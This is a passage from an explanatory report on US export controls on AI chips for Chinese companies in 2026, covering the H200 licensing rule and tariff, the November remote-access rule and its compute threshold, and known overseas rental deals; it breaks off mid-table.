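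The law firm Morgan Lewis called the conditions on remote users a significant departure from BIS's position that remote use is not an export. It suggested they might be an early sign of a wider change, which came in November.

### The 25 percent tariff

On January 14, 2026, the day before the rule took effect, the White House announced a 25 percent tariff on imports of a very narrow group of chips. As Pillsbury sets out, a chip falls under the tariff if it fits either of these bands:

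| TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

Importers don't pay the tariff on chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry or government, so it applies mainly to chips passing through on the way to other countries. Governments often refund import duties on goods that are re-exported, a practice called drawback, but drawback isn't available for this tariff.

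The tariff lets the government collect the fee that Trump had announced. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so charging Nvidia 25 percent when the chips leave the country would be difficult. A tariff applies when the chips enter the country, which the January rule ensures they do. According to Morgan Lewis, the president tied the tariff to the plan to allow H200 sales to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Pillsbury reports that commentators also see the rule and the tariff as a pair. It adds that importers may be able to avoid the duty with temporary import bonds, which cover goods that enter the country for testing.

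The limits for case-by-case review and the tariff bands do not cover exactly the same chips. Nvidia's older H100 has the same arithmetic speed as the H200 but a memory bandwidth of only about 3,350 gigabytes per second, which puts it under both review limits but outside both tariff bands.

### One order for Shanghai and Johor

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 2,000 H200s. It wants half for a data center in Shanghai and half for one in Johor, Malaysia, that belongs to its wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary. The company is not on the Entity List and has no military customers.

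For the Shanghai half, the exporter applies for a license with the full certification. BIS and the other reviewing agencies consider the application with no presumption for or against approval. If they approve it, the exporter brings the 1,000 chips from Taiwan into the United States and pays the tariff, which would be $7.5 million on a shipment worth $30 million. After a laboratory tests a sample, the chips can leave for Shanghai.

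The Johor half needs a license too, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Shanghai. BIS would presume denial if the chips went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. It would do the same if the exporter brought them through the United States, paid the tariff, used the same laboratory and signed the same certification, because the end user is not located in China or Macau. The exporter could cite these safeguards in arguing for an exception, but they don't entitle it to case-by-case review.

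The company can't avoid the presumption of denial by licensing all 2,000 chips for Shanghai and moving half of them abroad later. That move would be a reexport to a China-headquartered firm, so the same presumption would apply.

| Route | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| Taiwan to the United States to Shanghai | Case by case, with the certification |
| Taiwan straight to Shanghai | Presumption of denial |
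| Taiwan to the United States to Johor | Presumption of denial |
| Taiwan straight to Johor | Presumption of denial |
| Shanghai to Johor, at a later date | Presumption of denial |

According to Pillsbury, "corporate structure alone can disqualify" an application from case-by-case review, as it does for the Malaysian subsidiary. The Shanghai company might do better if it rented computing power from the Johor data center instead of owning it, because BIS reviews applications case by case when a data center will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

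### What BIS and other officials have said

In the January rule, BIS calls its eased policy for China necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The conditions attached to it are meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect the supply of chips to American customers. BIS writes only that the rule "maintains" the presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad.

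BIS's reason for controlling those companies in 2023 was that they could undermine the controls on China from abroad. It then presumed denial for China as well, so a data center in Johor would have given a Chinese company chips it could not get at home. This is no longer quite true for the H200, because the company can now apply to have the chip in Shanghai. By going to Johor, it would avoid only the conditions on a license for China, and BIS could impose those in Johor too.

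The closest thing to a current explanation is the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release about the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In it, BIS describes the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing "existing restrictions" through data centers in third countries. This is a reason to control rented chips, but it doesn't explain the restrictions on owned chips. In the rule itself, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" but doesn't discuss why those controls are now stricter abroad than in China.

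Trump's statements about the 25 percent fee explain part of the January rule, since they give the government a reason to want the chips to pass through the United States. They don't explain why it would turn down a Chinese company that would pay the same fee on chips for Johor.

### Possible explanations

**The safeguards work only in the United States.** An American laboratory can't test a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, and US customs officers can't collect a tariff on it. This is a good explanation for why BIS presumes denial for reexports and for shipments from factories abroad. But it doesn't explain why BIS also presumes denial for the third route in the table, from the United States to Johor. The laboratory could test those chips and customs officers could collect the tariff, just as they can for chips going to Shanghai.

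**Chinese companies could use subsidiaries to get around the rules.** Morgan Lewis infers that BIS wants to prevent circumvention through third countries, and gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent. The concern has some merit. The cap counts only chips that go to China or Macau, so if BIS extended case-by-case review to Johor, Malaysia, and changed nothing else, a Chinese company could buy chips for its Shanghai data center up to the cap and then keep buying for one in Johor. A subsidiary might also pass chips on to a company in China that BIS would have rejected.

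But BIS could solve the problem with the cap by counting chips for China-headquartered firms everywhere, since the same paragraph already uses that category. The list of remote users would also need little change, because it already covers Chinese companies wherever they are. Someone in Johor could hide a forbidden customer from BIS, but so could someone in Shanghai, where American inspectors depend on the Chinese government's cooperation. The risk of circumvention would justify conditions for offshore data centers at least as strict as those for China, but it is harder to see why it would justify refusing companies that accept the conditions.

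**Sales in China compete with Huawei.** Supporters of selling chips to China often argue that a company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its products. On this view, selling an H200 in Shanghai has a benefit that selling one in Johor lacks, because Huawei is a much weaker competitor outside China. The Chinese government apparently agrees that the H200 threatens domestic chips, since it has restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology.

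The January rule, however, does not mention Huawei, and its cap depends on how many chips Americans buy. A cap designed to take customers from Huawei would more naturally depend on Chinese demand. The argument also assumes that a company's purchases in China don't affect its purchases abroad, and vice versa. A company that can train its models in Johor needs fewer Huawei chips in Shanghai, so a sale in Johor may hurt Huawei too.

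**The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an exception for China but left an older rule on Chinese companies abroad unchanged.** That rule dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). By May 2024, § 744.23 gave an example of what BIS meant it to cover, "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" located elsewhere. Trump then announced sales to China, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. BIS needed the exception for China to carry this out, but nobody had promised anything to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia.

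The rule's drafting fits this account best. BIS put a new sentence about China at the start of the paragraph and kept the presumption of denial for everything else. It describes the offshore policy with words like "maintains" and "remains". It also issued the rule without first asking for comments, so it did not have to explain to exporters why a data center in Johor was treated differently from one in China.

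BIS staff clearly knew that the exception would not cover companies outside China, because the short rule mentions them several times. They may have thought that the risk of circumvention justified keeping the restriction, or they may have wanted to go no further than the president's announcement required. The text is consistent with both explanations. Perhaps nobody compared the two policies closely. A single plan looks even less likely given the November rule, which BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote.

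### Licenses, shipments and Beijing's limits

License records show that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China in 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came within six months. BIS normally keeps this license information confidential, but Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published it on November 19 using a power under the Export Control Reform Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

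BIS had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send. The cap may account for some of the gap, because exporters could send 3.4 million chips to China only if they had sold at least 6.8 million of the same models in the United States. BIS does not seem to have been reluctant. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

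Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all approved buyers, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, Inquisitr notes, although some approved companies were added only after they had their licenses. A company can be on that list and still qualify for a license, because the January rule's ban on military users relies on the EAR's definition of a military end user and does not refer to the Defense Department's list.

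Mast also sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in January 2026. According to Pillsbury, the bill would require a certification to Congress 30 days before BIS approved a license for advanced chips to any entity "with a nexus to a country of concern." That phrase would presumably cover both the data center in Johor and the one in Shanghai.

Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). More buyers were getting licenses at the time, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) describes deliveries as negligible.

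By then the main obstacle was China's own approval process for importing the chips, which also worked case by case. The first deliveries under it went to Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in August, James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, lower than the congressional records' figure for Tencent, and writes that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

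In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two Reuters sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on November 17 the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but had no current plans to send more. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from data center chips in China, as Betz (2026) also reports in *Nvidia halts China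 AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may not have recorded all of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high. In either case, the number of approved chips is a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies have gained at home.

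Hong Kong is one of the few places acceptable to both governments. BIS counts it as part of China, so chips going there can get case-by-case review, and Beijing has let companies keep chips there that it won't allow into the mainland. But Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A company with chips in a Hong Kong warehouse and a data center in Johor would need another US license to move the chips there, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial.

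## What happens when a Chinese firm rents computing power abroad instead of owning it?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent AI chips in another country without anyone needing a US license. Now the license requirement depends mainly on the amount of computing power. If a data center outside the United States gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H200s provide, the company that ships the chips to the data center usually needs a license, but it can also be the operator who needs one. BIS reviews these applications case by case, whereas it presumes denial if the Chinese company wants to own the same chips.

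### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion, which is a written answer to a company's question about how the rules apply to its business. BIS concluded that cloud computing, or providing computing capacity over a network, is not subject to the EAR. The regulations control goods, software and technology, and a cloud provider that runs a customer's calculations on its own machines doesn't send the customer any of these.

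BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A provider could let foreigners use software on its servers without making an export, unless they could download the software or they received code, a license key or controlled technology.

The 2009 opinion became much more important once BIS began to control AI chips, because Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they needed a license to buy. BIS knew this by 2023, when it asked the public, in the same rule that restricted purchases, how it might deal with Chinese companies that develop AI models on rented infrastructure. It did not restrict the rentals themselves until three years later.

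In the meantime, BIS tried a narrower approach. On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The guidance did not change the 2009 opinion and relied on older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A seller might need a license to ship chips to a foreign cloud provider if the seller knew that the provider would train a model for such a company and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that already had the chips might need a license before using them to train such a model. American companies and individuals could also need a license to help with the training, even if no chips moved.

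Few rentals would have met these conditions. A Malaysian operator could still rent chips to a Chinese company that wanted to train a shopping assistant. That model might later be useful to an army, but the operator would have broken the rules only if it knew, or had reason to know, about that use beforehand.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress proposed to deal with the problem through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate.

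BIS could write the November rule without this bill because the rule controls chips but not the service of renting them. It requires a license when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip knowing that it will go into a data center with large Chinese customers. BIS already had authority over all three transactions. Wiley's lawyers therefore think the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

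Under this approach, BIS has no transaction to license when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, because no chip leaves the country. The bill might fill this gap by letting BIS regulate the access itself.

### Which data centers need a license

The new control, § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of advanced chips if the company supplying them has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The ultimate-parent test is the same as for purchases. "Significant" means that the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) is more than 12,000,000.

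According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips under 3A090, servers under 4A090, and related ".z" products, software and technology. High-bandwidth memory (3A090.c) is excluded. Nvidia's H20 also appears to fall outside the rule because its speed is just under the 3A090 limit, so an operator could apparently rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies without a license under § 744.24. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has nearly as much memory bandwidth as the H200, which makes it much more useful for running models than for training them.

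The control covers "direct or indirect" access, and computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a Chinese company. If a Japanese operator rents servers to a cloud broker in Singapore, and the broker resells the time to a developer in Shenzhen, the control covers the developer's use. An operator that never asks the broker about its customers may well have "reason to know" about that use.

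It is less clear what counts as access to computing power. A company that rents servers and installs its own software plainly has it. If a company pays to send many questions to someone else's model, it also uses a lot of chips, but it can't use them to train anything. BIS wrote that it was concerned about computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so operators can't assume that only training matters.

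A data center can become subject to export controls after it already has its chips. Suppose an operator in Osaka buys 800 H200s for a Japanese university. A year later the university leaves, and the operator rents the chips to a company from Hangzhou. The servers haven't moved or changed owners, but the EAR can treat their new use as an in-country transfer. The operator therefore needs a license before it accepts the new tenant. According to Morrison Foerster, this is true even if the holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

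A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American content is normally outside the EAR. The usual limit under this *de minimis* rule is 25 percent of the product's value, or 10 percent for a few destinations. BIS disallowed the exemption for this control, so a company abroad can't escape the control by building American chips into a larger foreign-made system if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the prohibited use. This probably affects few ordinary AI servers, because the chips account for most of their cost and would put them over the limit anyway. It could matter more for a complete supercomputer or a prefabricated data center.

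BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. It said these "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. The exemption could be large, since recommendations are central to the business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

An operator may have trouble checking whether a tenant qualifies. A tenant can use the same H200s to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and cloud customers usually don't let the operator see what they are running. If the tenant switches from recommendations to training above the threshold, the new use needs a license. Companies also increasingly build recommendation systems around large language models, so the two uses may be hard to separate even for an operator with full access to the records.

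### How many chips the threshold allows

A data center reaches the threshold with the following numbers of Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 215 | 27 |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. A Chinese company could have two racks of B300s without a license under § 744.24, but a third would take it over the threshold.

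At $30,000 each, 760 H200s would cost about $23 million. Their servers would draw roughly one megawatt of electricity, which is small for a modern AI data center but enough to train a model like V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that V3's full training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, not counting earlier research and experiments. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed, so 760 of them would need around 3,700 hours, or five months, to do the same work. Leading models now take far more computing power than V3 did, so the threshold is low enough to affect companies that want to train one from scratch. Companies could still train smaller models or adapt existing ones within it.

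The threshold is stricter for newer chips than it looks. The B300's TPP reflects its 4-bit speed, but developers still do much of their training with 16-bit numbers. In 16-bit work, the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast as the H200, so 215 B300s match about 490 H200s. A tenant who needs 16-bit arithmetic can therefore rent about a third less of it on B300s than on H200s before the operator needs a license.

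BIS does not explain in its summary of the rule why it chose 12 million TPP. The new limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that a buyer in most countries could receive without a license under one exception in the AI Diffusion Rule. The comparison is loose because that exception was for purchases and excluded companies from D:5 countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also left some doubt about whose chips to add together. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and in others to "companies". This matters to an operator with ten unrelated Chinese tenants who each rent 100 H200s. No tenant comes near the threshold of 760, but together they rent 1,000, so a cautious operator would add them up.

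### Two linked sites and one Chinese tenant

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that operate as one, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data over a network. A digital connection is enough, so the sites can be far apart.

Suppose a Japanese company has data centers in Tokyo and Osaka, and a developer from Hangzhou wants to rent 400 H200s at each. Each site would provide about 6.3 million TPP (400 × 15,800), well under the threshold, but the combined 12.6 million would exceed it. If the operator runs the two sites as one system, a company that knows about the arrangement needs a license to supply the chips. If the sites share nothing except an owner, they are counted separately and the tenant can rent all 800 chips without a license.

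The operator could also offer 350 chips at each site, for a total of 11.1 million TPP. That would keep the linked sites under the threshold until the operator upgraded the hardware. If it replaced the 350 H200s in Osaka with 350 B300s, that site alone would provide 19.6 million TPP.

Operators also have to consider how they divide their machines among customers. Many cloud companies keep one large pool of chips and assign them to jobs as they arrive. A tenant that typically uses 300 H200s might be able to draw on 5,000, and BIS could argue that the tenant has access to all 5,000. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to customers from D:5 countries and Macau from the rest. This would make it easier to count how much those customers can access, but the operator would lose some of the efficiency of a shared pool.

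The Hangzhou developer could also rent from several operators. If it rented 700 H200s from each of five unrelated operators, it would have 3,500 chips, but no operator would provide more than 11.1 million TPP. On the plain wording, none of them would seem to need a license. Training one large model across five separate clusters would be hard because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but the developer could easily run a copy of a finished model on each cluster. BIS might argue that the developer had linked the sites by connecting them itself, though the operators would have little chance of knowing it had done so.

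BIS is inconsistent about whether the control covers data centers in the United States. It describes the control as applying to data centers "wherever located", but elsewhere in the same document it refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centers. The narrower description fits the legal mechanism better, because deliveries within the United States aren't exports. A Chinese company can therefore rent 10,000 B300s in Oregon without triggering § 744.24. But if the Japanese operator linked its Tokyo site to one in Oregon, the Oregon chips might count toward the total, and a supplier could then need a license to send more chips to Tokyo.

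### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

Some data centers were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule on November 19, 2026. They must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue the service.

The deadline is tight because the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. The EAR give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and that period can pause while officials wait for more information. An operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting in February, leaving its tenant unsure whether to move.

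BIS wrote that an operator who misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual, because a company that acts without a required license has normally committed a violation, and BIS can fine it. A likely reason for the difference is that an operator who keeps renting the same chips to the same tenant has not exported, reexported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. BIS may have doubted that it could call this a violation, so it threatened to restrict the operator's supply of new chips, which it clearly controls. Most operators need new chips every few years, so the threat should be effective against a company that wants to stay in the business. It would matter less to one that planned to run its present machines until they wore out.

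The deadline might also affect data centers that Chinese companies own. A Chinese-owned data center in Johor that works for its parent in Beijing is supplying computing power to a company headquartered in China, so the wording of the new deadline seems to include it if it is above the threshold. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS let "bona fide operators" keep running chips they already had "until further notice", but it could treat the November rule as that notice. It would be odd for BIS to give a Malaysian landlord 90 days to get a license but let a Chinese-owned data center, with chips that arrived unlicensed, serve the same company indefinitely.

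### The new license requirement for five countries

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to any quantity and covers transfers within each country as well as shipments to it. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

This requirement makes the rental control easier to enforce. BIS now sees most large orders in Malaysia beforehand and can ask who will use the chips, whereas in Japan it learns of a Chinese tenant only if the seller or the operator notices and applies for a license. A local company in Malaysia also needs a license to resell its servers to another local company, which gives BIS a chance to stop chips that change hands several times before they disappear.

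In its summary of the rule, BIS does not give a review policy for the five countries. If it applies the presumption of approval it has generally used outside Country Group D:5, a Malaysian bank that wants H200s would probably get them, while a Chinese bank's Malaysian subsidiary would face a presumption of denial. A Malaysian data center with a large Chinese tenant would also need to satisfy the case-by-case review under § 744.24.

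The exemption for American-headquartered companies depends on regular reports, and accounts differ slightly on who must file them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies must file monthly reports, while the law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report. The law firm's version is more precise, but in many cases the difference doesn't matter, because an American cloud company that ships servers to its own data center is both the exporter and the recipient.

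The exemption removes only the license requirement based on the destination country. An American cloud company in Johor can bring 2,000 H200s into Malaysia without a license, but it needs one if it plans to rent them to a Chinese developer. The exemption still gives the company a considerable advantage over local competitors, which must wait for a license before installing chips for anyone.

In the same rule, BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, several of its license exceptions, and the 4E091 classification, which covered the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which helps companies move chips between countries while they are still developing or making them. It also reduced the ways chip factories and packaging companies can show that a chip from a designer in an affected country is not a controlled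 data center chip.

Removing classification 4E091 matters for rentals because the tenant usually wants to take the trained model home. BIS now controls the chips that a Chinese company might use in Osaka, but 4E091 no longer restricts copying a finished model from Osaka to Hangzhou. If the company trained the model below the threshold, it can have it in China without a license for the computing or, ordinarily, for the model itself.

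### Owner and tenant compared

A Chinese company that wants to use advanced chips in Japan could buy them for its own data center or rent them from a Japanese operator. The rules differ in nearly every respect. (Japan makes a better comparison than Malaysia because it does not need a license as a destination.)

| | The Chinese company owns the chips | The Chinese company rents the chips |
|---|---|---|
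| When a license is needed | From the first chip | Above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H200s |
| Who applies | The seller | The seller, or the operator if the use changes later |
| Whether the seller must have "knowledge" | Possibly not | Yes |
| Recommendation systems | No exemption | Exempt |
| How BIS judges the application | Presumption of denial | Case by case |

The last row has the largest effect for Blackwell chips. BIS presumes denial if a Chinese company wants to own B300s, whether in Shanghai or Osaka. If a Japanese company owns them and rents them to the Chinese company, BIS considers the application case by case, and its summary of the rule mentions no limit on how fast the chips can be. No application is necessary below the threshold. Renting abroad is therefore the most promising legal way for a Chinese company to use Nvidia's best chips outside the United States.

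In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "further aligning" the controls on remote access with those on physical shipment. The rule does bring them closer, since large rentals had been almost free of control. But a tenant still gets a much more lenient review than an owner, even if both would use the same number of chips to train the same model.

There are reasons to treat a tenant differently from an owner. A landlord can disconnect a tenant who breaks the terms, keep records of who logs in, and let inspectors into the building. The tenant also never possesses the servers, so it can't ship them to China. BIS can require any of this as a condition of a license. But these advantages depend on the landlord being willing to police its customer, and a landlord that gets most of its revenue from one Chinese company may be unwilling to do so.

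In practice, renting chips can be hard to distinguish from owning them. Suppose a Japanese operator borrows money to buy 5,000 B300s, and its lender agrees only because a Chinese company has signed a five-year contract for all of them. The contract pays for the chips in full, no one else will ever use them, and the tenant's engineers manage them remotely. The operator legally owns the chips, but BIS already required a license for chips that are "for" a China-headquartered firm, and it could argue that these are. The more the contract resembles a purchase, for example by letting the tenant buy the servers cheaply at the end, the stronger this argument would be and the greater the risk that BIS applies the presumption of denial.

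### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the November rule, BIS also made statements about the legal status of data centers that companies from D:5 countries or Macau had used remotely before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Wiley's lawyers read the earlier law in the operators' favor, writing that US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where the chips themselves would have needed a license.

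BIS's past statements give operators a strong case that ordinary commercial rentals were legal. BIS said in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this in 2014. In 2023 it asked for advice on how to address rented infrastructure, which would have been strange if it thought a license was already required. In May 2025 it described when training a model for a Chinese company might need a license, and limited this to weapons and military intelligence. And if chips for a Chinese tenant had always needed a license, BIS would have had no need for a new control, and setting a floor of 12 million TPP would have relaxed the old one.

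BIS has a better case against arrangements like the five-year contract for 5,000 chips. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. A tenant with exclusive use of a building full of servers uses them, and if it also chose the equipment, paid for it in advance and controls who can enter the room, it arguably received them too. The advisory opinions dealt with a provider that offers computing capacity as a service, not a company that buys chips on another's behalf and calls the arrangement a rental.

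General Prohibition 10 could apply to anyone who now knowingly services or finances chips that were shipped without a required license, even if the chips have been running for years. Lenders and insurers would then have to worry about old contracts as well as new ones. An operator that applies for a license by February also has to describe its existing Chinese business to the agency that might penalize it, which may discourage the companies with the most doubtful arrangements from applying.

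BIS issued the rule in "interim final" form, so it took effect immediately, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites. BIS can revise the rule in response but has no deadline for doing so, and existing services will need licenses just four weeks after the comment period closes.

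## How have Chinese firms obtained computing power abroad, and how much?

Chinese companies have obtained most of their known computing power abroad by renting it. Three well-documented deals cover about 53,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though the largest deal was still only planned when reporters described it. Estimates of the total are much higher, at around a million older H100 chips, which would be more than a third of all the AI computing power Chinese companies can use. Some companies also bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, but nobody has published good evidence of how many.

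In all these arrangements, the chips stay outside China and the user accesses them over a network. Smuggling, by contrast, means moving chips into China without a license, which has been illegal throughout this period. News reports sometimes confuse the two. PC Gamer, for example, wrote that 2,300 Blackwell chips "made their way to China via an Indonesian company", but the chips were in Jakarta and a Shanghai company was renting them.

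### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

The simplest arrangement is for a Chinese company to set up a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia and have the subsidiary buy and run servers for it. This generally required no license until November 2023. BIS says it has required one since then, although between May 2025 and May 2026 exporters could reasonably doubt that a license was needed.

During that year, many Chinese firms rushed to build data centers in Singapore and Malaysia and bought large quantities of Nvidia chips, according to Asia Times. Neither Asia Times nor Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* names any of these firms, and the number of chips is unclear, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). So the arrangement at the center of the legal dispute is the one that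 lacks a good public example.

The usual figure is "hundreds of thousands" of chips. Asia Times attributes it to industry estimates cited by Reuters, and Tom's Hardware to one source who spoke to the South China Morning Post. Both reports may well rest on the same remark. The source did not explain how the figure was reached, list the buyers or break the total down by type of chip.

Chinese firms could at least afford 200,000 Blackwell chips. A Japanese operator paid about $54,000 per chip in 2025, and at that price 200,000 would cost nearly $11 billion. Alibaba alone spent $7.6 billion on capital investment of all kinds between July and September 2026, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Tom's Hardware suggests that subsidiaries' purchases might also explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. But American cloud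 companies were building there too, so the rise is weak evidence of who bought the chips.

Chinese companies don't seem to have owned much AI hardware abroad by the third quarter of 2024. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States up to that quarter. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects, which made up 5 percent of the total value, and they had a negligible share of the value of projects meant for AI. Those figures include projects inside China, but they are probably too low, as the researchers warn, because little information about Chinese operators is public.

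### A lease in Indonesia

In 2025 INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, arranged to rent 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The chips belong to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which bought them in 32 racks of 72 for about $100 million. The racks were in place by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation.

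Aivres, the Californian server maker that sold Indosat these chips, reportedly found INF Tech as a customer first, and Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai also took part in the negotiations. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, heads the university's AI institute.

No step needed a US license under the rules at the time. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres inside the United States, so that sale was not an export. Aivres sold them to an Indonesian company in Indonesia, and exporting them there did not yet require a license. INF Tech received no hardware. According to PC Gamer, Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owns a third of Aivres' parent. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended, would apply only if that stake were at least 50 percent.

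INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said only that Indosat holds every foreign customer, American or Chinese, to the same rules.

At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the lease provides about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the remote access rule's threshold. If INF Tech still uses all the chips, Indosat needs a license by February 17, 2027 to keep it as a customer.

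### Data centers built for one tenant

ByteDance's deal in Malaysia is about 16 times larger. It began as an ordinary lease in February 2025, when ByteDance started renting servers with H100 chips from Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani planned to install 500 Blackwell racks for ByteDance, with a total of 36,000 B200 chips, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* (Tom's Hardware) adds that Aivres was to supply these racks too, and that the first payments had reportedly been made.

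Aolani told the Journal that it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so the new order would multiply its business by 25. Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was paying for the order. If ByteDance was paying, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" a Chinese company and needed a license even then.

Reuters reported that ByteDance planned to use the chips for research outside China and to serve customers worldwide. Nvidia defended the arrangement, saying that the rules are designed to let companies build and run clouds outside restricted countries. Tom's Hardware describes BIS as "on board" but quotes nobody from BIS. Since shipments to Malaysia didn't usually need a license then, BIS may never have been asked.

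Tencent's deal in Japan and Australia has the best figures. In July 2025 Datasection, a Tokyo company, agreed to buy 5,000 B200s for a data center in Osaka. It soon signed another contract for a site in Sydney, starting with 10,000 B300s. A report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives the prices:

| Site | Chips | Cost of chips | Three-year customer contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 5,000 B200s | $272 million | $406 million |
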